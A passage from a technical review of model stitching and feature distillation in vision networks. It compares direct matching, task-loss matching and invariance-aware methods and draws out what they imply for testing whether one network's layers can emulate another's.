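The CelebA donor differed from the receiver only in its starting weights and the order of its training images, so its result serves as an upper bound. At the last cut, it lost almost none of the advantage, while the ImageNet donor lost about a quarter with task-loss matching and more than a third with direct matching. Late ImageNet features are useful for describing faces, but they can't fully replace features learned from faces.

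### Donors trained in other ways

In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) used task-loss matching to test whether all good networks learn much the same features. They trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, using several convolutional designs and a vision transformer. Stitching each pair together at any layer raised the error by at most about 3 percentage points. The results were similar when the two networks trained on sets of images with none in common. This is the closest stitching experiment to the case where A and B learn from different images, although both sets came from the same collection and had the same ten classes.

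The donor's training method mattered little. Bansal and colleagues took three networks trained on ImageNet without labels and stitched the early half of each into a network trained with labels. The error rose by at most 5 points. They also tried donors trained with weaker labels. One had learned only to tell animals from objects, and others had trained on CIFAR-10 with 10%, 50% or 100% of the labels replaced by random ones. The first half of each of these donors worked as well as the receiver's own, except when all the labels were random.

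Layers from another network can even improve the network that receives them. Bansal and colleagues replaced the early layers of a network trained on 10,000 images with those of a network trained on 25,000, and the first network's error fell. The better features were apparently still compatible with the weaker network's later layers, which was not guaranteed.

Bansal and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of an inductive bias in stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method. Many weight settings fit a large network's training images, and in principle they could classify images in quite different ways, yet the method repeatedly produced networks whose halves were interchangeable. They conjecture that this holds for almost all pairs of networks trained in the same way, and call the property stitching connectivity. A bias of the training method would explain the interchangeable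 halves, but so might the networks' shared task and source of photographs.

In the first of two control experiments relevant to emulation, they stitched an untrained donor into a trained receiver. The penalty was large at late cuts but small at the first few layers, so success at an early cut is weak evidence of what the donor has learned.

In the second, Bansal and colleagues froze the first layers of an untrained 164-layer ResNet and trained all the layers above them from scratch. The resulting network could perform about as well as one whose frozen layers came from a trained network. They concluded that retraining many layers can make two networks look more similar than they are, so they kept the connecting layer small. An emulating tail of several layers carries the same risk, so the random trunk is an essential control.

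### Late layers stitched into early ones

Bansal and colleagues connected only corresponding layers. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, connected every block of layers in one network to every block in another, for all 256 ordered pairs of 16 small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. A donor layer worked well in place of almost any receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier, though they had expected it to work well in place of one or two layers at a similar depth. Features from near the end of one network could replace those near the beginning of another, and the joined network's accuracy stayed near 90%.

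If A's late layers could really reproduce B's early ones, emulation would work from almost any cut. Hernandez and colleagues suggested two explanations. The first is that late layers might keep more detail about the image than people usually assume, or might need to pass on only its class. The second, which they called the hacking hypothesis, is that the connecting layer might produce activations that are quite unlike the receiver's usual ones but happen to trigger the right answer.

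A small example shows how the second explanation could work. Suppose the images are again a white dog, a black dog, a white cat and a black cat. B's layer has two units. The first is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and the second is 1 for white animals and −1 for black ones. The rest of B uses only the first unit, $u$, and gives "dog" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-u})$. A's late layer has only one unit, which is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats.

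| Source of the activations | Activations for the white dog | Accuracy | Task loss | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B itself | (1, 1) | 100% | 0.31 | 1 |
| Direct matching | (1, 0) | 100% | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| Task-loss matching, partway through training | (10, 0) | 100% | 0.00005 | −40 |

Direct matching copies A's unit into B's first unit and sets B's second unit to its average, because A has no information about colour. Task-loss matching can lower the loss further by increasing the first unit, which makes B more confident in the right answer. The loss keeps falling as the activations move away from anything B normally produces. Accuracy is perfect in every row, even though A has no information about half of what B's layer represents.

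Csiszárik and colleagues had seen the same trade-off in a real network. They started task-loss matching from the direct-matching solution, and as the joined network's answers improved, R² fell. R² could hardly have risen, since direct matching had already maximized it on the training images, but its fall shows that the two objectives lead to different activations.

Hernandez and colleagues tested the hacking hypothesis by measuring how far the connecting layer's output was from the receiver's normal activations. Layers trained with direct matching usually produced closer output than layers trained with task-loss matching, but the difference was too small to confirm or rule out the hypothesis. The directly matched layers also gave low accuracy, even after 30 passes through the images, compared with four passes for task-loss matching.

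### Why task-loss matching misleads

In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) found much stronger evidence for the hacking hypothesis. They trained ten copies of ResNet-18 and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, each from different starting weights, and stitched every layer to every other. Any sensible measure should rate a layer as more similar to itself than to any other layer in its network, since a connecting layer that copies its input gives a perfect match. The measure should probably also pick out the corresponding layer in another copy. The table shows how often each method identified the right layer. "Direct matching, by distance" means that they compared activations, and "by accuracy" means that they ran the matched activations through the receiver.

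| Method | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, transformer | Other copy, ResNet-18 | Other copy, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |

With task-loss matching, a ResNet layer often appeared more similar to some other layer than to itself, and a transformer layer did so about three times out of four. Picking a layer at random would give the right match 12.5% of the time for the eight ResNet blocks and 8.3% for the twelve transformer blocks. No method was good at finding the corresponding layer in another transformer, perhaps because neighbouring transformer layers are hard to tell apart.

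To find the cause, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to distinguish the layer's activations for CIFAR-10 images from its activations for unrelated images. They then gave the detector the connecting layer's output for CIFAR-10 images. After task-loss matching, the receiver gave right answers from this output, but the detector could usually separate it from the receiver's normal activations, often perfectly.

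This happened even with some layers stitched to themselves. Balogh and Jelasity started task-loss training from the direct-matching solution, which for a layer stitched to itself is just a copy, so the training moved away from a perfect match to gain a little on the task. With direct matching, high accuracy went together with normal-looking activations, and accuracy was low when the activations looked abnormal.

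The accuracies that Lenc and Vedaldi and Bansal and colleagues reported show that the donor's activations hold enough information to give the right classes, but not that the donor could reproduce the receiver's activations. Balogh and Jelasity also note that task-loss matching is still good evidence when it fails, because if a connecting layer can't get the right answers even with this much freedom, the two halves really are incompatible. The Places donor's 65% error at Conv5 is therefore evidence that the two networks differ.

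The apparent match between late and early layers is weak evidence that one can reproduce the other, because distant layers usually matched poorly under direct matching, the objective closest to emulation. A single linear layer added to a late part of A probably won't reproduce an early layer of B. A deeper tail might do better, but these experiments don't test one.

### Right answers from different information

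Two networks can classify the same images correctly for different reasons. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that stitching can miss this difference entirely. They successfully stitched together networks with very different biases, and even networks trained on different tasks and kinds of data. Clustered random noise could also stand in for the early half of a network trained on handwritten digits or ImageNet. If each cluster corresponds to one class, the connecting layer only has to map each cluster to something the receiving network labels correctly, so no information about what the images look like has to pass through.

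Direct matching doesn't always avoid this problem, according to Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. They trained a donor on CIFAR-10 pictures with added pixels whose colour gave away the class. The donor learned to rely on these pixels and did barely better than chance on ordinary pictures. They then stitched it into a normal CIFAR-10 network, using pictures that contained the coloured pixels. In the deep layers, the joined network agreed closely with the receiver under every objective, including direct matching.

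This is probably because a classifier's deepest layers vary mainly by class, as in the CIFAR-10 networks that Kornblith and colleagues compared, so a donor that encodes only the class can predict much of the activity in those layers. Shuffling B's activations within each class would reveal this in an emulation experiment, because the coloured-pixel donor should score no better on the real activations than on the shuffled ones.

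Athanasiadis and colleagues proposed a different remedy, invariance-aware stitching. For each training image $x$, they start with random noise and adjust its pixels for 200 steps to produce an image $x'$ that gives almost the same activations as $x$ at the cut in A. They train the connecting layer on these artificial images, with B's response to $x'$ as the target, and test it on ordinary ones. If B also responds to $x$ and $x'$ in the same way, the connecting layer works on both. If its responses differ, the connecting layer has learned the wrong target for $x$ and the joined network fails.

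The target has to come from B. If it were the label, using $x'$ in place of $x$ would change nothing, because $x'$ inherits the label of $x$ and A responds to both in the same way.

With this method, the coloured-pixel donor's agreement with the receiver quickly fell to chance. The donors ranked in a sensible order, from the slowest fall to the steepest: the receiver itself, a network with different starting weights, one that had learned its features without labels, and the coloured-pixel network. In a separate test, the colour cues appeared only in the images used for stitching, so neither network had learned them. Ordinary stitching used the cues under every objective, but the invariance-aware version largely prevented this. An emulating tail could pick up such cues in the same way, which is another reason to repeat the experiment with images from several sources.

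For emulation, generating the artificial images amounts to a deliberate search for pairs that no tail can handle because A treats them as the same and B treats them as different. But the images start as noise, and a network's behaviour on them may matter little for photographs, so they are better used as an additional test than as the main one.

Stitching is also more demanding when the receiver's task requires more information than an image's class. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used world models, which predict how a scene will change after an action. A planner uses the predictions to choose actions, so errors build up from one step to the next. Each model had a frozen vision network followed by a six-layer predictor. The vision networks were DINOv2, SigLIP (trained to match pictures with captions) and MAE (trained to fill in missing parts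 of pictures). The researchers joined the first three predictor layers of one model to the last three of another and measured how often the planner succeeded in two simulated navigation tasks.

| First half | Second half | Success in PointMaze | Success in Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
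| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

On their own, the DINOv2 and SigLIP models had succeeded in 90% and 86% of Wall trials, and the MAE model in 56%. Joining DINOv2 and SigLIP therefore lowered the success rate considerably but preserved most of the ability. The MAE model worked tolerably as the second half in Wall but was useless as the first half. Li, Ma and colleagues explain that the connecting layers can align features but can't supply information that the first half lacks.

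The result is hard to compare directly with the image studies because the connecting parts were small two-layer networks instead of single linear layers, and a second one adjusted the final output. The table also doesn't include a test with an untrained first half, so it doesn't show how much these parts contributed by themselves. The researchers left out the ResNet-based model because its features didn't fit the predictor's format, so the stitching results provide no evidence about transfer between convolutional networks and transformers.

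### Which objective emulation should use

An emulation study should train its tail by direct matching, because the aim is to test whether A can produce B's activations, and task-loss matching trains the tail for task performance instead. Direct matching also needs no labels. If labels were used, the tail could learn the classes from them, and this could be mistaken for knowledge already in A's trunk.

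The exact formula for a linear tail also rules out bad training as a reason for failure. Li, Yosinski and colleagues couldn't rule this out for their maps. Csiszárik and colleagues found that connecting layers trained from random starting weights sometimes got stuck at poor solutions, while those that started from the exact direct-matching solution did consistently well. The final layer of a longer tail could start the same way.

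Direct matching has the same weakness as R², in that it gives the most weight to the features that vary most, whether or not B uses them. Csiszárik and colleagues demonstrated this by limiting the connecting layer to 4, 8 or 16 directions of variation. Task-loss matching then gave much better answers than direct matching, which had used its few directions for large variations that mattered less. Lenc and Vedaldi had found something similar when they trained maps to undo the effect of turning an image upside down. From the third layer on, maps fitted to the activations came closer to the right activations than maps trained on the task, but gave more wrong answers.

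Athanasiadis and colleagues designed a compromise called functional latent alignment. It feeds the connecting layer's output through B and compares the result with B's normal activations at every layer from the cut to the last hidden layer:

$$\sum_{l=j}^{L-1} c_l \, \frac{\big\lVert \hat{B}_l(x) - B_l(x) \big\rVert}{\big\lVert B_l(x) \big\rVert}$$

$\hat{B}_l(x)$ is B's activations at layer $l$ when B runs on the connecting layer's output, $L$ is the number of layers in B, and the weights $c_l$ add up to 1. The first term is direct matching, apart from the scaling. The later terms penalise errors that change B's later activations. They leave out the final output, which is the easiest part to get right by a trick.

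In most of Athanasiadis and colleagues' tests, functional latent alignment gave closer agreement with B than direct matching did. In the invariance-aware version, the two were about equally good at ignoring the artificial colour cues, except in a small vision transformer, where direct matching was clearly better. They found no single best objective. The drawback of functional latent alignment for emulation is that B's later layers help to train the tail, so they may be partly responsible for a fast result. Direct matching should therefore supply the main measure of speed, the number of images needed to reach a given R².

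The formula also helps diagnose a tail already trained by direct matching. If the relative error falls from 0.4 at layer $j$ to 0.1 two layers later, the tail has mostly missed features that B discards. If the error grows from 0.1 to 0.4, the tail has missed something small that B depends on. Training a second tail of the same design with functional latent alignment would then show whether A's trunk held the missing information. If that tail and one trained on the task both fail, either the information isn't there or a tail of that size can't extract it.

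The functional test should compare the emulated network's answers with B's own instead of with the labels, since a joined network can be more accurate than B by failing to copy B's mistakes. Athanasiadis and colleagues use a score that compares all the class probabilities, $p$ for B and $q$ for the joined network:

$$\frac{p \cdot q}{\max(p \cdot p,\; q \cdot q)}$$

If B gives "dog" 90% and "cat" 10%, and the joined network gives them 60% and 40%, both choose "dog", so comparing their top answers shows no difference. The score is 0.58 divided by 0.82, or 0.71.

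R² and the functional test should be used together because each can be unreliable alone. Balogh and Jelasity tested how well different measures tracked real differences between layers, defined by how accurately a linear classifier could predict the class from each layer. For directly matched layers, the receiver's accuracy tracked these differences consistently well, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.98 across three datasets and two architectures. The distance between activations did about as well in some cases, but showed no significant correlation in one test on ImageNet ResNets.

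## Training several layers or a whole network to imitate another's hidden layers

A single connecting layer can only recombine features that network A already computes. A tail of several layers can also build new features, so it should match B's activations more closely, but its success is weaker evidence about A. Most of the evidence on longer tails comes from feature distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's hidden layer. Researchers usually train the whole student because they want a smaller or more versatile network. Their results therefore show whether a network can learn to reproduce B's layer, but not whether A already held the information.

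### How FitNets imitates a hidden layer

Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, wanted to train students that were deeper and thinner than their teachers. Earlier students had copied only the teacher's answers. Romero and colleagues also picked a layer in the middle of the teacher, the hint layer, and had a layer in the middle of the student, the guided layer, learn to predict it. The two layers usually differ in size, so a small trained layer called the regressor converts one shape into the other. For each image $x$, the loss is

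$$\frac{1}{2} \big\lVert u_h(x) - r(v_g(x)) \big\rVert^2$$

where $u_h(x)$ is the hint layer's activations, $v_g(x)$ is the guided layer's and $r$ is the regressor. Apart from the factor of ½, this is the emulation objective. The difference is that emulation trains only the tail, while in FitNets every student layer up to the guided one starts from random weights and learns together with the regressor. In a second stage, the whole student learns from the labels and the teacher's answers.

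The regressor is a convolution, which keeps it small and can also change the size of the maps. For example, a 3-by-3 filter that never extends past the edge shrinks a 10-by-10 map to 8 by 8.

On CIFAR-10, the student had 17 convolutional layers and about 2.5 million weights, compared with 9 million in the teacher. Its 11th layer learned to imitate the teacher's 2nd. The student reached 91.6% accuracy and the teacher 90.2%. Imitating the teacher's hidden layer seems to have mattered a great deal, because when Romero and colleagues trained the first half of the student on class labels instead, the second stage failed. A version of the student that used labels as extra targets at many layers reached 88.2%.

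A thin network can learn a useful version of a wide network's hidden layer, even at a very different depth. But the student's accuracy doesn't show how closely its guided layer matched the teacher's hint, and a student that is more accurate than its teacher can't be an exact copy of it.

### Teachers and students with different architectures

A convolution can match the shape of one layer's output to another's, as in FitNets. Differences in scale are harder to handle. If one teacher's activations are a hundred times larger than another's, the same learning rate won't suit both.

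Wei, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning Rivals Masked Image Modeling in Fine-tuning via Feature Distillation*, normalised the teacher's features before training the student to match them. They call this whitening, although it is simpler than the usual operation of that name. They subtract each feature vector's mean from its entries, then divide by the entries' standard deviation. The vectors (1, 3) and (10, 30) both become (−1, 1), so a student can match the normalised features perfectly without being able to recover the originals. Researchers who use this method in an emulation experiment should therefore report whether they computed R² on the normalised or the original features.

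The students were transformers that started from random weights and learned to imitate the last feature map of an existing network, over up to 300 passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs. After being fine-tuned to classify ImageNet, most students were 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than their teachers. Normalising the targets accounted for 0.2 to 1.0 points of this gain, depending on the teacher.

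Wei and colleagues also compared how the teachers and students computed these features. In the teachers' deeper layers, the attention heads (parallel attention steps within a layer) all attended across about the same distance in the image, while in the students' deeper layers the distances varied much more. The students' attention also depended more on how far apart two patches were and less on where each one was in the image. A change to the architecture partly explained this, but a similar shift appeared without it. Matching the teacher's last layer evidently didn't require the student to compute it in the same way. If a whole network can imitate another's features without adopting its attention patterns, then success in tuning only the last layers to do so is poor evidence of a shared mechanism.

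In *Knowledge Transfer from Vision Foundation Models for Efficient Training*, Vemulapalli, Pouransari and colleagues (2023) used two large transformers as teachers for two small mobile networks that rely heavily on convolution. One method trained the student to match the teacher's features, then fine-tuned it on a task. The other trained the teacher on the task, then trained the student to match the teacher's answers. Matching answers did better on all five tasks, by as much as 11.6 points, and needed up to nine times less computing.

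Vemulapalli and colleagues suggest that small students can't learn everything a large teacher has learned, so it is better to transfer only what the task requires. That is plausible, but their comparison favours the method that trains students on the task used to test them. It shows that imitating features is an inefficient way to learn a task, but doesn't measure how well the students imitated those features. Some students also outperformed their teachers. On satellite images, one reached 94.6% while its fine-tuned teacher reached 92.6%, probably because the student had seen many more unlabelled satellite images.

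Another way round the mismatch is to compare both networks in a shared space. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFT*, did this for SigLIP2, a network trained to match pictures with captions. They measured how similar the teacher's output $\hat{s}$ and the student's output $s$ were to the same set of caption vectors $t_1, t_2, \dots$, and turned the similarities into probabilities:

$$p_i \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\hat{s}^\top t_i}{\tau_t}\right), \qquad q_i \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{s^\top t_i}{\tau_s}\right)$$

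The constants $\tau_t$ and $\tau_s$ control how sharply the probabilities favour the closest captions. The student minimises the KL divergence between $p$ and $q$, so it has to rank the captions as the teacher does but doesn't have to copy the teacher's coordinates.

This freedom is limited. If $p$ and $q$ agree exactly, then $\hat{s}/\tau_t$ and $s/\tau_s$ have the same dot product with every difference between two caption embeddings. With enough varied captions, the two vectors must then be equal, by the same reasoning that Roeder and colleagues applied to classifiers. The method mainly changes how much each error counts while the match is imperfect. Errors in directions that distinguish captions add much more to the loss than other errors.

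### One student with several teachers

The RADIO family of networks extends feature distillation to several teachers. The student has one shared trunk and a small output head for each teacher. The loss is a weighted sum of the student's errors in matching each teacher, and training adjusts the heads and the trunk together.

*C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version whose three teachers learned from different images in different ways: SigLIP2, DINOv3 (trained on images without labels) and SAM3 (trained to outline objects that a user names). The larger student has 631 million weights, less than a tenth as many as its DINOv3 teacher.

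| Test | Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet pictures by comparing them with text | SigLIP2 | 84.8 | 83.1 |
| Labelling each part of a scene, with a new linear classifier | DINOv3 | 55.9 | 55.2 |
| Outlining named objects, with the student in place of SAM3's image encoder | SAM3 | 54.1 | 44.7 |

The first and third rows are functional tests of imitation, because the student's output has to work with a part of the teacher that the researchers kept. The second row shows only that the student's features are about as useful as DINOv3's. The SAM3 result varied a lot with the kind of picture. On one set of mostly natural images, the student scored 45.9 against SAM3's 47.3, but on sports equipment it scored 46.5 against 65.5. An emulation experiment that used only one kind of photograph could miss such a gap.

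Training a student on several teachers requires balancing them. Squared error gives more weight to a teacher whose features vary more, and in one earlier set of four teachers the largest standard deviation was 191 times the smallest. Ranzinger and colleagues normalise the features with PHI-S, which rotates each teacher's features so that every dimension has the same variance, then divides all the dimensions by the same number. If two uncorrelated dimensions have variances of 9 and 1, a rotation of 45 degrees gives both a variance of 5, and dividing by $\sqrt{5}$ brings both to 1. PHI-S scales every direction equally, so any given prediction has the same R² before and after. This makes it better suited to emulation than Wei and colleagues' normalisation.

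We can approximate R² for an earlier RADIO student with about 320 million weights by dividing its average squared error on each teacher's patch features by the variance of those features, then subtracting the result from 1.

| Teacher | What the teacher learned to do | R² without rescaling | R² with PHI-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | Outline objects | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| DINOv2 | Learn from images without labels | 0.45 | 0.60 |
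| SigLIP | Match pictures with captions | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| DFN CLIP | Match pictures with captions | 0.14 | 0.21 |

Without rescaling, the student learned most from SAM, whose features vary most. Rescaling slightly reduced its accuracy on SAM and improved its accuracy on DINOv2 by much more. Even with all its weights trainable, the student explained only about a fifth of the variation in the two caption-trained networks' features. That could be because the student was too small, because its capacity was split among the teachers, or because those networks' patch features are hard to predict.

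These values are no higher than the R² above 0.6 that Moayeri and colleagues found for many single linear maps. The comparison isn't fair, because their maps predicted one summary vector per image, while the RADIO student predicted a vector for every patch. But it does show that the choice of target can matter more than the number of layers trained.

A student with several heads doesn't resemble all its teachers equally internally. *RADIO1D* (2026), which reuses C-RADIOv4's training recipe, reports that the pattern of CKA scores within C-RADIOv4 resembles DINOv3's. After further training as part of a system that answers questions about pictures, the pattern became more like SigLIP2's. The student had learned to imitate both teachers, so successful imitation alone wouldn't have shown which one it resembled.

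A student can also learn from teachers trained on separate collections of images. In *Med-RADIO* (2026), each specialist teacher covers one type of medical image and supervises the student only on images of that type, while a generalist teacher covers all the types. The heads translate between the architectures. A single trunk can evidently serve networks with very different training data, but it learns from all of those networks.

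This kind of training takes a lot of computing. One RADIO student with 98 million weights needed about 14,000 hours on A100 graphics chips, over three rounds of 300,000 steps. A network that needs this much training to imitate its teachers didn't start with their features in an easily used form.

### Freezing part of the student

*GRAFT* includes a comparison close to the emulation experiment. Zhao and colleagues took a student that had already learned to imitate DINOv2 and taught it to imitate SigLIP2 as well, changing different parts of the network.

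| What learned | ImageNet accuracy, a test of the new skill | Scene labelling, a test of the old one |
|---|---|---|
| A new transformer head on a frozen encoder | 75.5% | 45.5 |
| Small added matrices inside the network (LoRA) | 76.2% | 45.7, with the matrices removed |
| The whole student | 82.6% | 35.4 |
| The whole student, with the full GRAFT method | 81.2% | 46.0 |

The frozen encoder with a new head reached 91% of the accuracy of the fully trained student, so the features learned from DINOv2 already contained much of what ImageNet classification requires. Training the whole student added 7 points but hurt performance on the original task, because it changed the features that task depended on. After such training, the trunk no longer represents what A originally learned.

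When the encoder was trained along with the head, accuracy was 80.4% with a one-layer transformer head but only 75.9% with a three-layer head. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a more powerful head doesn't by itself resolve the mismatch between student and teacher.

The comparison is limited evidence about emulation because it reports accuracy instead of R², and DINOv2's features are good for classifying ImageNet pictures whether or not they resemble SigLIP2's. It also has no untrained encoder as a control, so it can't show how much of the 75.5% came from the head.

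Where the frozen part ends also matters. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues tested this in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), the study mentioned at the start. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each. Then they copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, and trained new layers above them on the other half. The first two layers transferred almost perfectly, but accuracy fell when they copied more, partly because later features were more specific to the original classes.

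Their control experiment revealed a second cause. They copied and froze a network's first layers, then retrained the rest from random weights on the same classes. Although the frozen features already suited the task, accuracy dropped when they split the network in the middle, around the fourth and fifth layers. Neighbouring layers there had adapted to each other during the original training, and the new upper layers did not relearn how to use the frozen ones. The drop disappeared when they let the copied layers train too.

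A tail that starts from random weights could fail for the same reason, even if the trunk holds everything the tail needs, which is a problem for the reinitialised-tail control. If a random tail learns slowly from a middle cut, the old tail may just have been well adapted to that trunk, so the slowness would be weak evidence about B. Repeating the experiment at several cuts would show whether the slowness is confined to the middle.

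Yosinski and colleagues also froze random, untrained layers, and accuracy was close to chance with three or more frozen. Bansal and colleagues later found that a 164-layer ResNet could do well with untrained first layers, perhaps because its shortcut connections carry the image past them and many trainable layers remain. The random-trunk control can therefore be very weak or very strong, depending on the architecture.

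### Which layers carry reusable features

In *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned networks on medical images from three starting points: the weights learned on ImageNet, ordinary random weights, and random weights with the same mean and variance in each layer as the ImageNet weights. The third starting point keeps the general scale of the trained weights but none of the features.

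On 3,662 pictures of retinas, a small vision transformer scored 0.68 when it started from ordinary random weights, 0.72 from random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and 0.89 from the trained weights. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the correct grades. A 50-layer ResNet scored 0.85, 0.85 and 0.89. The transformer, which has fewer built-in assumptions about images, gained far more from earlier training on other photographs. On about 224,000 chest X-rays, the ResNet gained almost nothing from the trained weights.

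To find out which layers accounted for the benefit of pretraining, Matsoukas and colleagues used ImageNet weights up to a chosen block and random weights with matching statistics above it. Most of the benefit came from the early layers in transformers but was spread more evenly over the depth of convolutional networks. If emulation works the same way, a transformer could keep most of the benefit with only its early layers frozen, while each additional frozen layer of a convolutional network would add a little more.

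These networks learned to predict labels, and fine-tuning could change all their layers, so the results describe good starting points rather than what a frozen trunk can support. They also show why last layers that tune quickly are ambiguous evidence about inductive bias. The network with the weakest architectural bias gained most from its trained weights, so a transformer trunk's advantage over a randomly initialized one may come mostly from the photographs it was trained on.

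### Passing on attention without features

A network's attention patterns determine which parts of an image exchange information, while the information itself comes from the network's features. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (2024), Li, Tian and colleagues transferred only the attention patterns from a teacher to a student. The teacher was a 24-layer transformer that had learned to fill in missing parts of ImageNet pictures. In one version, the student used the teacher's attention patterns directly and learned everything else starting from random weights. In the other, the student computed its own attention patterns and was trained to match them to the teacher's.

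| Training method | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| From scratch, with no teacher | 83.0% |
| Student uses the teacher's attention | 85.1% |
| Student learns to match the teacher's attention | 85.7% |
| Fine-tuning all the teacher's weights | 85.7% |
| Student uses the attention of an untrained network | 72.7% |

The attention patterns alone were therefore enough to match ordinary fine-tuning. The later layers' patterns were more useful. Copying attention in the last 12 layers gave 84.8%, compared with 83.4% for the first 12. In the medical results, the early layers of transformers mattered most, but the two studies transferred different things. A student may learn good early features by itself if the copied attention patterns determine how later layers combine them.

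Li, Tian and colleagues then used CKA to compare the students' features with those of the fine-tuned teacher. The students' features were no more similar to the teacher's than those of a network trained from scratch. Averaging the predictions of a student and the fine-tuned teacher raised accuracy to 86.3%, which suggests the two made different mistakes.

So two networks can share attention patterns in every layer and reach the same accuracy without having similar features, as measured by CKA. A low CKA doesn't rule out a good linear map, though, so a tail might still have predicted the teacher's features from a student's. Wei and colleagues' students, by contrast, imitated the teacher's features but developed different attention patterns. A test of emulation covers only the features, so it wouldn't show whether two networks share attention patterns.

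Copying attention was less useful when the teacher had learned from a different set of images. With a teacher trained on COCO, a smaller collection of everyday scenes, fine-tuning all the weights gave 85.2% accuracy on ImageNet, while copying only the attention gave 83.1%. Apparently, part of what looks like a general way of processing images is specific to the images a network was trained on.

### When a student fails to match its teacher

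In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues found that students often gave quite different probabilities from their teachers, including students large enough to match them exactly. The researchers identified optimisation as a main reason, because training didn't find suitable weights even though they existed. The choice of images also affected the match, and a closer match didn't always make the student more accurate.

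That study compared answers, not hidden layers, but the same difficulty applies to a tail of several layers, because no exact formula gives its best-fitting weights, as one does for a linear map. When a tail fails, the experimenter should first try other starting weights, learning rates and training lengths, then test the tail on a target it is known to be able to reproduce, such as a later layer of A.

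Some mismatches between student and teacher are deliberate. Ranzinger and colleagues found that their teachers' feature maps contain patterns unrelated to the picture, such as artefacts along the borders and scattered bright patches. Students learn to copy these patterns, first in the heads and then in the trunk. To prevent this, the researchers shift the picture by different random amounts for the student and each teacher, so the student's input doesn't determine exactly which patch it has to match. Their student leaves out some of DINOv3's stray patches. This omission would lower R², even though the student may have kept everything useful.

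Differing from the teacher can even help. SAM3 failed to outline people in one of its own demonstration pictures when given the word "person", but succeeded when C-RADIOv4 replaced its image encoder.

### How fidelity depends on tuned layers and training time

None of these experiments measured R² while unfreezing the network layer by layer, so any estimate must combine results with different targets and scores. The GRAFT comparison suggests that a head on a frozen trunk can achieve most of what full training does when the trunk already has rich features. The rest of the improvement seems to require changes throughout the network, since LoRA's small adjustments gained only 0.7 points over the frozen encoder. The gap between a frozen trunk and full training could be much larger for a target that needs fine detail. The student's trouble with SAM3 suggests this, though the match was poor even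 with the whole student trained.

Training more of the last layers should help most while the frozen part still includes late layers, which discard information. Once only the first few layers are frozen, training them too should add little, because they transfer almost perfectly between networks. In a convolutional network, performance may dip when the boundary between frozen and trained layers falls in the middle, where neighbouring layers depend on each other. These expectations come from networks that learned labels and might not hold for networks trained to reproduce hidden activations.

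Training a whole network took more than ten times as many passes through the data as fitting a linear map. Moayeri and colleagues fitted their linear maps in six passes through ImageNet's photographs. Wei and colleagues trained whole students for 100 to 300 passes, and Vemulapalli and colleagues needed about 100 passes through a set of scene photographs to come close to their best result when matching a teacher's answers. Training only the last few layers of an already trained network would probably take a number of passes between these.

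Researchers chose these training lengths to get good results, so the figures don't show how soon a tail would reach a given R². The frozen-encoder test in GRAFT would be a good way to measure that. It already has a trained trunk and a teacher that learned from different data. One would only need to record R² for different numbers of images and unfrozen layers, and do the same with an untrained encoder for comparison.

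## What late layers keep of earlier computations

Cutting A near its end keeps the tail small, but by that point A may have lost information that B's hidden layer contains, or encoded it in a form that a small tail can't decode.

### Present or easy to extract

Each layer of a simple network receives the image only through the layer before it. The data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, limits what such a chain can preserve. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then

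$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The same limit applies to what A's layers reveal about B's activations, since both networks start from the same image. A later layer of A can't hold more information about B's layer $j$ than an earlier one does.

An invertible network is the extreme case, because each layer's activations exactly determine those of the layer before. An unlimited tail on its last layer could therefore emulate any layer of any network, but a limited tail could still fail. For example, a layer could represent the four animals from earlier with one unit for species (1 for dogs, −1 for cats) and one for colour (1 for white, −1 for black). The next layer keeps the first unit but replaces the second with the product of the two. This step is invertible, because multiplying the two new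 units gives back the colour. Yet a linear map from the new units to colour has an R² of 0, since white and black animals have the same averages on both units. A tail with one hidden layer could learn the multiplication and reach an R² of 1.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained linear probes to predict the ImageNet class from each block of a trained 50-layer ResNet. The probes misclassified 94% of images after the first block, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the 13th and 31% after the last. The pixels contained all the information the network used to predict the class, and almost every block made the class easier to extract. The same processing can make other information harder to extract, such as the exact position of an edge.

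### The sizes in a 50-layer ResNet

| Place in the network | Shape | Numbers per image |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 |
| Output of an early block | 56 × 56 × 256 | 802,816 |
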